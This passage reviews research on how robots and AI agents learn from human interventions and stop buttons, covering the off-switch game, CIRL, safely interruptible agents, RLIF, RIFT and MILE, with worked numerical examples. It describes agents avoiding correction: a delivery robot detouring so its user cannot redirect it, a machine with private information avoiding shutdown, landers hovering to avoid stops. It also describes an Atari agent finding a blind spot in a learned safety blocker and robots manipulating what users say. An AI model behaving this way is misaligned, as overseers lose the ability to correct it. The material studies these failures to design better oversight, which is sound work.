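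One reply is that a machine should not defer to an unreliable signal. Neth accepts this for a machine with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, since the machine would defer to people anyway. If deference depends on the prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard. This is a serious objection to the off-switch game as a guarantee of safety. It is a weaker objection to the idea that machines can learn from interventions, because a machine that doesn't always obey them still has a reason to take them into account.

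People can also look unreliable because they have no settled preference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that someone forced to choose between options she cannot compare will appear irrational to the machine, since she may choose differently each time. An off switch forces this kind of choice, because she must either press it or not.

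Sometimes the person's judgement is sound but she lacks information. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that the load will probably topple. The operator on the floor cannot see this. To her, a safe grab is worth 430 and a hazardous one −840, and she puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent. She therefore expects the grab to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and would let it go ahead even though overseeing it costs her nothing.

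In Tong's game, the robot can only act or ask, and asking carries a penalty of 100. The robot predicts that the operator would approve, so it makes the grab without asking. If both took a question as a sign of danger, she would stop the robot, and they would be better off by 96 on average. In this model, the robot learns what the operator values mainly from her overrides, which can happen only after it asks, so a robot that expects its questions to be useless also stops learning about her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information can lead a machine to avoid being shut down, even when the person is rational and both share the same payoffs.

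### The delivery robot that takes a detour

A design flaw can make a robot avoid correction even when the person is reliable and her feedback is free. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, illustrates this with a delivery robot in an essay on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. The robot has collected an item from a shop and assigns a 60 per cent probability to the user wanting it at home and 40 per cent to the office. One route to her home passes the restaurant where she is having lunch. If she saw the robot heading the wrong way, she could tell it, and it would change course.

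A simple robot finds the reward that best explains her past behaviour and then maximises it. Its current best explanation is that home delivery is worth 1 and office delivery 0. Under these values, passing the restaurant carries a 40 per cent chance that she will redirect the robot to the office, where it would score 0. The robot does better to take a detour to avoid her.

Averaging the two possible rewards doesn't remove the flaw. Home delivery is then worth 0.6 and office delivery 0.4, so avoiding her yields 0.6, while passing her yields only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

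| What the robot maximises | Value of avoiding her | Value of passing her |
|---|---|---|
| Her most likely wish, by its current estimate | 1 | 0.6 |
| The average of her possible wishes, by its current estimate | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Her actual wish, which it treats as a fixed unknown | 0.6 | 1 |

Under both flawed designs, the robot evaluates future outcomes using its current estimate of her preferences, even though it predicts that her feedback will change that estimate. It therefore treats a correction as replacing its goal with a different one. Making the robot ignore her feedback doesn't help, because it would then go to her home however much she protested, and would still avoid her if she might switch it off.

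In the last row of the table, her wish is a fact about the world, like the location of her office. The robot doesn't know this fact and can't change it. Its goal is to deliver the item where she wants it, and a correction makes that more likely. It would now take a detour to find her, as long as the penalty for the detour was less than 0.4. To build this in, the designer has to score each plan by what the robot will know after all its interactions with her, including future ones. If the designer uses only past observations, the result is the simple robot again.

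Christiano describes another remedy, in which the robot learns what the user thinks of its methods. If asked whether the robot should avoid her so that she couldn't correct it, she would predictably say no. A robot that learned this would take the direct route without any calculation about information. Christiano considers this approach less principled, but easier to adapt to machines with limited memory and computing power.

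Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, doubted that designers could easily keep the unknown fixed. In a discussion under Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), Christiano argued that a robot has no reason to manipulate its user if her values are settled before its first action. Armstrong replied that most proposals for learning values violate this condition. If the designer defines the user's wish as whatever she says when asked, and the trip to the office uses more energy, the robot can gain by pressuring her to say "home". Christiano answered that this would be a strange definition to choose, and that designers would more naturally treat her words as evidence of an underlying wish.

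*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines a learning process as "uninfluenceable" if the reward depends only on the environment and lies outside the machine's control. The machine then cannot manipulate what it learns.

Treating a user's preference as fixed but unknown works badly when she changes her mind. If she decides she wants the item delivered to the office instead, a robot that assumes her preference never changed has to treat either her earlier behaviour or her new instruction as a mistake. The designer could define the target as what she wants at the moment of delivery, but the robot could then influence what she wants by talking to her on the way.

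### The person who gives up on a puzzle

Even with a fixed unknown, the machine needs a model of how the person's behaviour reflects her wishes, and the model can be wrong. Suppose someone wants to solve a difficult mathematical puzzle but can't without a hint. A machine has the solution but incurs a small penalty for giving a hint. In the strict version of CIRL, the machine assumes that she follows the best strategy for getting what she wants, so she would have solved the puzzle if she had wanted the answer. When she gives up, the machine concludes that she didn't want it and withholds the hint. Even if the machine has good evidence that the puzzle is too hard for her, the assumption prevents it from using that evidence to infer her wishes.

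The machine can avoid this error if its model includes her ability. Suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that she wants the answer, the answer is worth 10 to her if she wants it, and a hint costs 1. If the model gives people who want the answer a 10 per cent chance of solving the puzzle unaided, her giving up lowers the probability that she wants it only to 47 per cent, and a hint is worth 4.7 on average. If the model overestimates her ability and sets that chance at 95 per cent, the probability that she wants the answer drops to about 5 per cent and a hint is no longer worth giving.

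The silence of an owner who has never found the robot's stop button creates the same problem. A commenter on Armstrong's post observed that more data of the same kind may not help, because behaviour can't distinguish people who like apples from people who irrationally act as if they do. The machine can sometimes get better evidence by changing what the person is able to do. It could give her one hint and see whether she returns to the puzzle, or show the owner where the button is.

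### Machines that ignore interruptions

Some designers want a machine to accept interruptions without learning anything from them. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, use the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, which nobody intended to teach it.

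Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's policy rather than as part of the task. The robot should then learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns action values. Suppose the robot takes an action, earns r and ends up in situation s′. Two standard algorithms then adjust its estimate of the action's value towards these targets:

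- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available next;
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), the value of the action the robot actually takes next.

The factor γ discounts later rewards. If a person takes control in s′, the forced action lowers Sarsa's estimate but doesn't enter Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after an interruption, it updates on an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. They leave open whether algorithms that search for a policy directly can also be made safely interruptible.

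The guarantee has a practical drawback. If people interrupted a robot every time it went outside, it would never learn the value of carrying boxes. So in the proofs, the button works only some of the time at first, and the probability that it works rises towards 1 as the robot learns.

The method also assumes that the designer has given the robot the correct reward, so the robot cannot learn what the person wants from an interruption. Suppose the warehouse owner brings the robot in because rain ruins the boxes, and the designer left this out of the reward. A robot that learned from her interventions could work out that it should stay inside on wet days. A safely interruptible robot will keep going out, and she will have to fetch it on half its trips for as long as she owns it. If she gets tired and stops, the boxes get wet. An owner with waterproof boxes would end up with the same robot,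 because neither owner's interruptions affect what it learns.

Ignoring interruptions makes more sense when they express no preference about the task, as when a technician stops a robot to clean its sensors or a child presses the button for fun. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this work as complementary to their own. A machine could in principle use both methods, but it would have to tell which interruptions express a preference, even though a press of the button looks the same either way.

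## Robots trained to avoid being stopped

Orseau and Armstrong wanted a robot to learn nothing from being interrupted. Other designers instead treat each interruption as a punishment and train the robot to behave so that nobody has to step in.

### Minus one for every intervention

In the simplest method, *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the robot's last action before an intervention earns a reward of −1, and every other action earns 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then searches by trial and error for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Because the algorithm learns action values, which include expected later rewards, earlier actions that made the intervention likely also lose value.

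Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment. Training the car to avoid interventions instead teaches it to stay out of such situations. The person then only has to recognise when the robot is doing badly, which is often easier than acting well after taking over.

In most of the experiments, the supervisor was simulated. It stepped in with 95 per cent probability when the robot's action was worth less than about 97 per cent as much as the action the supervisor would have taken, and with 5 per cent probability otherwise. This is a noisy version of the centaur model's override rule, with a very low threshold.

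A simulated hopping robot learned from a supervisor whose own hopping scored about 15, on a scale where a strong expert scores 100. The robot reached 108 with RLIF and 25 with HG-DAgger, which copies what the supervisor does when it takes over. The timing of the interventions carried much of the information. When a robot hand learned to turn a pen under a supervisor that succeeded about 10 per cent of the time, RLIF succeeded in 64 per cent of trials if the supervisor stepped in at bad actions and in 28 per cent if it stepped in at random. Poor judgement lowered performance by a similar amount. Under one weak supervisor, a walking robot scored 103 when the supervisor judged actions accurately and 34 when it judged them badly.

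Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm could fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every test trial.

They also prove a limit on how far the robot can fall short of the best possible behaviour. Part of that limit is

δε / (1 − γ)

where δ is the override threshold, ε is roughly the share of the time in which the robot acts differently from the supervisor, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, as in their experiments, this term can reach 100 times the threshold. A supervisor who lets a small loss pass at one step will let it pass at every step, and the losses add up. The cost of stepping in therefore limits what a robot can achieve by avoiding interventions.

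Later methods often combine the penalty with other signals. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) adds it to a reward for completing the task and also learns from the person's corrective actions. The penalty is largest just before an intervention and smaller for earlier steps, and it applies only to the first few interventions in each attempt, so that it doesn't outweigh the reward for success. This method still needs someone to define success, which is easier for inserting a peg than for loading a dishwasher the way one household likes it.

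### The labour of watching

Six years before RLIF, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much human time this kind of training takes. A person watched software agents learn three Atari games, which were slowed down so that the person could react, and blocked every action that would lead to a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's vetoes, called a "blocker", took over from the person.

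In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the blocker prevented every catastrophe, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In *Road Runner*, it reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the *Road Runner* blocker failed after 16 million frames. The agent could score more by dying and replaying the first level, and it found a corner of the screen where the blocker didn't detect the danger.

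Penalizing agents without blocking their actions worked less well, because the agents never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. In *Pong*, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Once an agent avoids a mistake, it gets hardly any new data about it, and it can gradually stop avoiding it. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

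They estimate the human time needed to train a blocker as follows:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In *Pong*, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. At first, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. After it had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

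Each example therefore takes longer to collect as the machine improves. If the dishwasher robot makes one serious mistake a week, its owner will need more than two years to provide 120 interventions.

Recent robots learn from far less data, but people still have to watch them. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), the share of steps under human control fell from 15–20 per cent early in training to 0–3 per cent near the end. That share covers only the steps when the operator acted, and the operator may still have to pay attention during the rest. *UniIntervene++* notes that such systems generally rely on the operator to monitor the robot, decide when to intervene and make the correction. According to *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HIL-SERL, which other researchers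 often build on, needs human intervention throughout training, at a high labour cost.

Saunders and colleagues used an overseer who allowed mediocre play and blocked only catastrophes. They compare this to a car learning to drive, which may go slowly but must never hit a pedestrian. An overseer who intervenes only to prevent catastrophes tells the machine very little about which of the tolerable behaviours is best.

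### The set of behaviours that nobody stops

Pronovost and colleagues examine what a robot can learn when an emergency stop is its only feedback. They released their paper in February 2026 as *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* and later retitled it *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They argue that avoiding stops is usually necessary for doing a task well, but often not sufficient. For example, a robot is failing if it is about to hit a wall, heading the wrong way, or stuck, but a supervisor might stop it in only one or two of these cases.

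The geometry starts from state-action visitation, which is the share of its time that a robot spends taking each action in each situation. Later steps count for less:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(the robot is in s and takes a at step t)

Every policy produces one list of these shares, and the list is enough to reconstruct the policy in the situations the robot reaches. In any possible list, no share is negative, the shares add up to 1, and the robot isn't in a situation more often than it starts or arrives there. These constraints are all linear, so the possible lists form a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a polygon or a cube but usually with many more dimensions.

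Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor stops action a in situation s. The robot's overall rate of stops is then Σ μ(s, a)φ(s, a), a weighted sum of the shares. On a flat-sided shape, the points that minimize a weighted sum always form a face, such as a corner, an edge or a whole side. If the robot can avoid stops altogether, this face contains every behaviour that the supervisor never stops.

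Suppose the dishwasher robot can put a wine glass on the upper rack, put it beside the cast-iron pan or leave it on the counter. Its policy is some mixture of the three, so the possible policies form a triangle with one option at each corner. If the owner stops the robot only when it reaches for the space beside the pan, the policies she never stops lie along the edge between "upper rack" and "counter". If she wants the upper rack and stops the other two options, only the "upper rack" corner remains.

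Interventions are more informative when this face is smaller. Suppose a larger task passes through ten situations, each with three possible actions, only one of which is right. A robot that always does the same thing in the same situation has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible policies. Only one of these avoids being stopped if the supervisor stops every wrong action, but 39,366 do if the supervisor stops just one wrong action in one situation.

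The override threshold largely determines which kind of supervisor the robot has. In their main experiments, Pronovost and colleagues simulated a supervisor who stops the robot whenever

Q\*(s, π\*(s)) − Q\*(s, a) > B

Here π\* is the best policy and Q\* gives its action values. This is the override rule from the centaur model, with B in place of the intervention cost. When B is close to zero, the supervisor stops nearly every mistake. As B rises, the supervisor stops the robot less often and the face grows. RLIF did well with a simulated supervisor whose threshold was very low, so its results don't show that avoiding interventions would be enough with a supervisor who tolerates more.

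### The lander that never lands

In Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task, a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. Pronovost and colleagues recorded how a skilled policy flies, then used a supervisor that stopped the lander whenever it entered conditions the skilled policy avoids. One version of the supervisor based its stops on the lander's horizontal position and another on its vertical speed.

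A lander trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. A landing without a stop earns 0, and so does hovering until time runs out. A stop earns −1. If a landing attempt has even a 5 per cent chance of provoking a stop, its expected reward is −0.05, so hovering is better. The learned behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, because many behaviours earned the same reward.

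The same thing happened in a milder form with Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot. It bounced up and down and moved forward slowly when trained only to avoid stops.

A supervisor who follows the override rule might not stop a hovering lander either. One more moment of hovering wastes only a little fuel and time, so the loss may never exceed the threshold. The optimistic passenger never took the wheel for the same reason. Real supervisors would probably be less patient, since those in *Q-OIL* reacted to stalled progress, so hovering is more of a risk with supervisors who watch only for danger. Coding models trained to avoid negative feedback have a similar problem, because an answer can avoid complaints without being useful.

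### Staying close to the prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' remedy is to use the robot's prior policy as a second source of information. A lander that has learned from examples of landing already tends to go down, even if it often crashes. Their method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for the policy π that maximises

E Σₜ γᵗ [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω D(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ]

The first term is the penalty for stops. In the second, π₀ is the prior policy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy's choice of actions is from the prior policy's. The weight ω sets how strongly this difference is penalized, and setting it to zero gives RLIF.

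The robot works under supervision, receiving a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise, and residual Q-learning updates its policy. The cycle repeats until stops are rare enough. Residual Q-learning treats the prior policy as if it already maximised some unknown reward, and adds the new reward to that one. It doesn't need to work out the unknown reward, so the prior policy can be learned by copying demonstrations.

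The central theorem states that residual Q-learning, with a suitable setting, finds exactly the policy that maximises this objective. That policy has a simple form:

π(a | s) ∝ π₀(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / ω)

Here Q(s, a) is the sum of the stops expected after action a and the penalty for any later departures from the prior policy, both counted as negative numbers. Each action starts with its probability under the prior policy and loses some of it if it is expected to lead to stops or later departures. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

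Suppose the robot's makers built its prior policy by copying many households, and the policy puts the wine glass on the upper rack 30 per cent of the time, beside the pan 50 per cent and on the counter 20 per cent. The owner stops the robot only when it tries to put the glass beside the pan. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from the formula.

| Weight on the prior policy (ω) | Upper rack | Beside the pan | Counter |
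|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any share | 0% | The rest |
| 0.001 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 44% | 27% | 29% |
| 100 | 30% | 50% | 20% |

With no weight on the prior policy, a robot that leaves every glass on the counter is as good as one that uses the upper rack. With a small weight, the robot chooses whichever never-stopped behaviour is closest to what it did before. With a very large weight, it ignores the owner.

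The formulas in Pronovost and colleagues' proofs also imply a guarantee. If the supervisor would never stop the behaviour that the person wants, the optimal RIFT policy is at least as close to that behaviour as the prior policy was, for any ω above zero. It is strictly closer if the prior policy ever provoked a stop. Closeness depends on how much probability the robot gives to the wanted actions. If the owner wants the upper rack, for example, that probability rises from 30 to 60 per cent when ω is small. A policy that is closer in this sense can still fail at the task, since one remaining mistake may crash a lander.

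Another theorem covers supervisors who sometimes stop good behaviour. A small update moves the robot towards the wanted behaviour if

Σ φ(s, a) [μ_robot(s, a) − μ_wanted(s, a)] > 0

The condition requires stops to fall mostly on things the robot does more often than the person would want. The supervisor doesn't have to see the robot's actions, as long as they stop it in places where it shouldn't be. Random stops don't satisfy the condition on average. A supervisor who stops the robot whenever it is close to finishing will make the robot worse.

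### Late, missed and mistaken stops

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT with thresholds B of 1, 3 and 5 on a lander whose prior policy succeeded about half the time. RIFT had a higher success rate than RLIF throughout, and its advantage was largest when the stops were least informative. The best ω was lower when stops were more informative, but any value within a factor of about ten of it worked nearly as well.

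They then made the simulated supervisor less reliable. The table shows how often the trained lander succeeded.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops as intended | 62–66% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the moments that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops 80% of good runs | 47% | 92% |
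| Wrongly stops 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

The RLIF results are uncertain by up to 27 percentage points either way, so small differences within that column mean little. The gap between the methods is clear in every row except the last.

Missed stops do little harm because they only shrink the average penalty. If the supervisor misses 99 per cent of bad actions, the average penalty falls from 1 to 0.01. In the wine glass example with ω = 0.001, the smaller penalty would still cut the weight of the space beside the pan by a factor of about 22,000. Mistaken stops do more damage because each one ends the run before the robot can see what would have happened next.

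This tolerance of missed stops requires a lot of data. The lander trained for 2.5 million steps, which would take a person about 23 days to watch without a break, at the 0.8 seconds per observation that Saunders and colleagues measured in slowed-down *Pong*. An average penalty of 0.01 is useful only if the robot repeats the mistake often enough to estimate that average. If a robot made one bad placement a week and its owner missed 99 out of 100, the owner would intervene about once every two years.

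When the supervisor stopped the lander only in conditions that a skilled policy avoids, RIFT usually landed where RLIF stayed in the air. RIFT still sometimes crashed under the supervisor who watched only the lander's horizontal position, because that supervisor never intervened to prevent a hard landing. Pronovost and colleagues also tried supervisors who stopped some of the vertical speeds that the skilled policy itself uses. RIFT then learned to approach the pad very slowly and, if the first attempt failed, to circle back and try again, which neither the prior policy nor the skilled policy had done.

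The results also depended on how the algorithm recorded a stop. If it treated a stop as the end of the task, the lander learned to avoid stops even when they carried no penalty, because stopping early removed any reward it could have earned later. Its success rate collapsed. Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot similarly learned to stay indoors because it was shut down in the rain. Pronovost and colleagues avoided this problem by having the algorithm assume that the task would have continued after the stop.

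No human supervisors took part in these tests, but Iavorskaia and colleagues provide some evidence from real robots that the combination can work. They trained one policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, froze it, and trained a second policy to correct it. After at most 45 minutes of supervised practice on each task, the two policies together outperformed imitation policies trained on 100 demonstrations. Penalizing interventions made training substantially more efficient. However, the operators followed a set rule about when to step in, and success was clearly defined, so personal taste played little part.

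### What remains of the prior policy

The formula for the RIFT policy also suggests whose preferences the robot ends up with. This is an inference from the theorem, and none of these experiments tested it with people who wanted different things.

Two actions with the same consequences for stops and later departures have the same Q, so their probabilities keep the same ratio as in the prior policy. Where interventions are sparse, the prior policy therefore determines what the robot does. If the robot's makers copied that policy from many people, the robot will behave like those people except where its owner stops it and in the steps that lead up to a stop.

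Two owners of the dishwasher robot might disagree about wine glasses. One wants them on the upper rack, and the other wants them left on the counter to be washed by hand. Each would tolerate the other's choice rather than get up, but both stop the robot from putting a glass beside the pan. With a small ω, both end up with the same robot, which uses the upper rack 60 per cent of the time and the counter 40 per cent. Both are better off than before, but the owner with the more common preference gets her way more often, and that won't change if they simply go on letting the robot use both places. If only 1 per cent of households used a fourth location, its share would rise to just 2 per cent for an owner who preferred it. To get more, she would have to stop placements that she doesn't think are worth the trouble of stopping.

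The way researchers run these policies can give the average action even more weight. When Pronovost and colleagues tested their landers, they used the central action of the policy's distribution instead of sampling from it. During training, they also replaced the prior policy with a narrow bell curve around its own central action, because the original distribution made learning unstable. This was harmless when the prior policy was copied from a single simulated expert, but with a prior copied from many people, it could erase the minority's choices. If half the people in the data steer a robot to the left of a table and half to the right, the central action of a single bell curve fitted to both may steer it straight into the table.

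The inference is weaker when interventions are frequent and precise. If an owner stops every placement except the one she wants, only one behaviour remains and the prior policy hardly matters. The inference also assumes that the robot learns about each situation separately. Neural networks generalise, so one stop beside the pan might make the robot more careful with all glassware, or with everything near the pan. That could spread an individual's preferences further than the formula suggests, or to the wrong cases.

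The prior policy must also contain information that the stops don't provide. Pronovost and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from RIFT when they had trained the prior policy on the same interventions. With a random prior policy, RIFT did worse than RLIF. If the prior policy gives an action zero probability, such as opening the cupboard where an owner keeps her wine glasses, the theorem doesn't apply, and no number of stops will lead RIFT to take that action.

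## Robots that model why a person steps in

RLIF and RIFT attach the same penalty to every stop, whether the owner ran across the kitchen or was already standing beside the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık instead train the robot with an explicit model of how she decides whether to step in, which includes the effort it takes. Their method, MILE (model-based intervention learning), fits this model to every moment of supervision, including those when she doesn't step in.

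### From expectation to intervention

In the centaur model, the machine shows the person each action before carrying it out. Korkmaz and Bıyık consider this unrealistic for a robot arm, which would have to stop and announce every movement. In MILE, the person decides whether to step in based on what she expects the robot to do.

The model starts with her intended action. If she took control in situation s, she would choose action a with probability

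π_h(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where Q is the action value by her own reckoning. Researchers call this the Boltzmann model. It makes better actions more likely but leaves room for some inconsistency.

She also has a mental model of the robot, π̂, which gives the probability she assigns to each action it might take. She forms this model by watching the robot, and it can be wrong.

The chance that she steps in depends on how much better her intended action is than what she expects:

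P(intervene | s, a) = Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c )

E is the average over the actions she expects from the robot, and c is the intervention cost. USC RASC, a robotics centre at the University of Southern California, says in its account of MILE that this cost can be physical or cognitive effort. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given number, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent, Φ(1) is 84 per cent and Φ(−2) is 2.3 per cent. The formula is a noisy version of the centaur model's override rule. Averaging it over her possible intended actions gives the overall chance that she intervenes in that situation.

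Suppose the owner of the dishwasher robot wants a wine glass on the upper rack and expects the robot to put it beside the cast-iron pan. She rates the upper rack 2 higher. If c is 1, she steps in with probability Φ(2 − 1), or 84 per cent. If c is 4, the probability is Φ(2 − 4), or 2.3 per cent.

The robot doesn't know her action values, but under the Boltzmann model it can do without them, because

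ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

A gap of 2 means she would choose the upper rack about 7.4 (e²) times as often as the space beside the pan. Korkmaz and Bıyık can therefore write the whole model in terms of policies, and the robot will run the same policy that they use to explain her interventions.

### How silence becomes data

MILE trains two neural networks together. One is the robot's policy, which stands in for π_h in the formulas, and the other represents her mental model of the robot. At each step the two networks yield a predicted chance of intervention, P, and training reduces the average of two losses:

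- an intervention loss, which is −ln P if she stepped in and −ln(1 − P) if she stayed silent;
- an imitation loss, which is −ln π(her action | s) and applies only while she is in control.

The intervention loss adjusts both the policy and the mental model, while the imitation loss adjusts only the policy. After training, the robot keeps only the policy.

If the networks predict an 84 per cent chance of intervention and she does nothing, the intervention loss is 1.84. If they had predicted a gap of 0 instead of 2, the loss would have been 0.17. Training therefore narrows the gap, which makes the policy favour whatever she expected the robot to do more than it did before. The table shows how the cost changes the strength of this evidence.

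| | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she steps in when the gap is 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Chance that she steps in when the gap is 0 | 16% | 0.003% |
| Silence is more likely at a gap of 0 than at 2 by a factor of | 5.3 | 1.02 |
| An intervention is more likely at a gap of 2 than at 0 by a factor of | 5.3 | about 720 |

When stepping in is easy for a person, her silence and her interventions are equally strong evidence about her preferences. When it is difficult, her silence provides almost no evidence and a single intervention provides very strong evidence, but she intervenes only about 2 per cent of the time when the robot is wrong.

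The action the robot actually takes doesn't appear in the formula for P. If the owner wrongly believes that the robot has learned to use the upper rack, she will stay silent while it reaches for the space beside the pan. Her silence then counts as evidence for the upper rack, provided the second network has captured her mistaken belief. If that network instead represents her as expecting the robot's actual move, training treats her silence as tolerance of the space beside the pan. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people have an accurate mental model and list this as a limitation.

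The imitation loss also has a weakness, because it treats her actions during takeovers as typical of what she would generally do, but according to the formula she takes over mainly when she feels strongly. Suppose she would put glasses on the upper rack 80 per cent of the time, on the counter 18 per cent and beside the pan 2 per cent. If she expects the robot to choose the pan and the cost c is 4, about 98 per cent of her takeovers will end at the upper rack, so a high cost makes her preferences look more uniform than they are.

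### When the designer gets the cost wrong

The centaur machine had to infer the person's intervention cost. In MILE, the designer sets it. If the designer's c differs from her real cost, the gap that best explains her behaviour is off by the same amount:

inferred gap = real gap + (designer's c − her real cost)

| Her real cost | Designer's c | How often she steps in | Real gap | Inferred gap | What the robot learns |
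|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% | 2 | 2 | She prefers her action by 7 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 84% | 2 | 5 | She prefers her action by 148 to 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.3% | 2 | 2 | She prefers her action by 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 2 | −1 | She prefers the robot's action by 2.7 to 1 |

Setting c too low is probably worse than setting it too high. If c is too high, the robot mistakes casual adjustments for strong objections, but those adjustments also show it what she wanted, which limits the damage. If c is too low, the robot mistakes her reluctance to get up for approval, and she takes over too rarely to correct the error.

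Two owners may want the same thing, but one has arthritis and finds the controller hard to use, so she steps in less often. If the robot assumes that stepping in takes both owners the same effort c, it will conclude that she likes its default behaviour better. She then has to live with more of its mistakes, and as she leaves them uncorrected, the robot becomes more confident that she doesn't mind them.

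A designer could try to estimate c for each person, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the person's mental model of the robot. Someone who finds it easy to step in and someone who expects the robot to blunder will both intervene often. Only the intervention loss trains the mental-model network, so either cause can account for frequent interventions during training. Korkmaz and Bıyık reduced this ambiguity in their tests with people by showing each participant three runs of the robot and initializing the network with the same three runs.

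Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied the problem for reward learning in general. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person, much as the gap does here. But they also constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) suggest that a wrong model can do more harm than the irrationality it leaves out. Assuming the Boltzmann model for everyone reduced a robot's accuracy far more than people's irrational habits did when the robot knew about them. One simulated person was short-sighted and walked towards a small reward because she could not see a larger one further off. The robot that assumed the Boltzmann model inferred that she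 liked the small one nearly as much.

In practice, c in MILE is hard to interpret as effort. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it to 3 for a simulated lunar lander and 150 for a simulated arm pressing a button, because log-probabilities differ in scale between the tasks' policies. They also changed the width of the bell curve, σ, so that the formula became Φ((gap − c)/σ). With the values they used for their real robot arm, c = 70 and σ = 100, a robot that does exactly what the person would have done still has a predicted intervention rate of Φ(−0.7), or 24 per cent. Here c looks more like a setting that brings the predicted intervention rate into a realistic range than a measure of effort.

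### Tests in simulation and with people

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on the lunar lander and on three tasks for a simulated robot arm, which had to open a drawer, insert a peg and press a button. Each robot began with a mediocre policy, and a simulated expert supervised it for 15 attempts, or 5 for the lander. They tuned c so that interventions took up less than 30 per cent of the steps.

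The MILE paper compared its method with five others, giving each the same number of interventions. HG-DAgger copies takeovers, and RLIF learns from the penalty for being stopped. IWR and Sirius copy both the robot's actions and the person's, but weight them differently. The fifth was a plain neural network that predicted interventions without MILE's formula. MILE had the best success rate or tied for it on every task. HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius matched it on the lander task, and RLIF matched it on peg insertion. RLIF probably had too little data on the other tasks, since its own experiments used far more practice.

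In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, the robot trained after every attempt. Within 10 attempts, MILE matched the success rate of the expert supervising it, and it later exceeded that rate. On the drawer task, the methods based on copying became competitive when they also received up to five full demonstrations, but they levelled off at about the expert's success rate.

The comparison favours MILE in one respect, because the simulated expert used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene and so behaved just as the robot's model assumed. The simulations therefore don't show what happens when c is wrong or when the person decides in some other way.

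Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a real robot that had to fit an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, with very little clearance. The robot's prior policy, trained on 120 human demonstrations, couldn't do the task. A person watched and could take over at any time with a games controller. After four rounds of training, with only 12 supervised runs in total, MILE reached an 80 per cent success rate. HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved.

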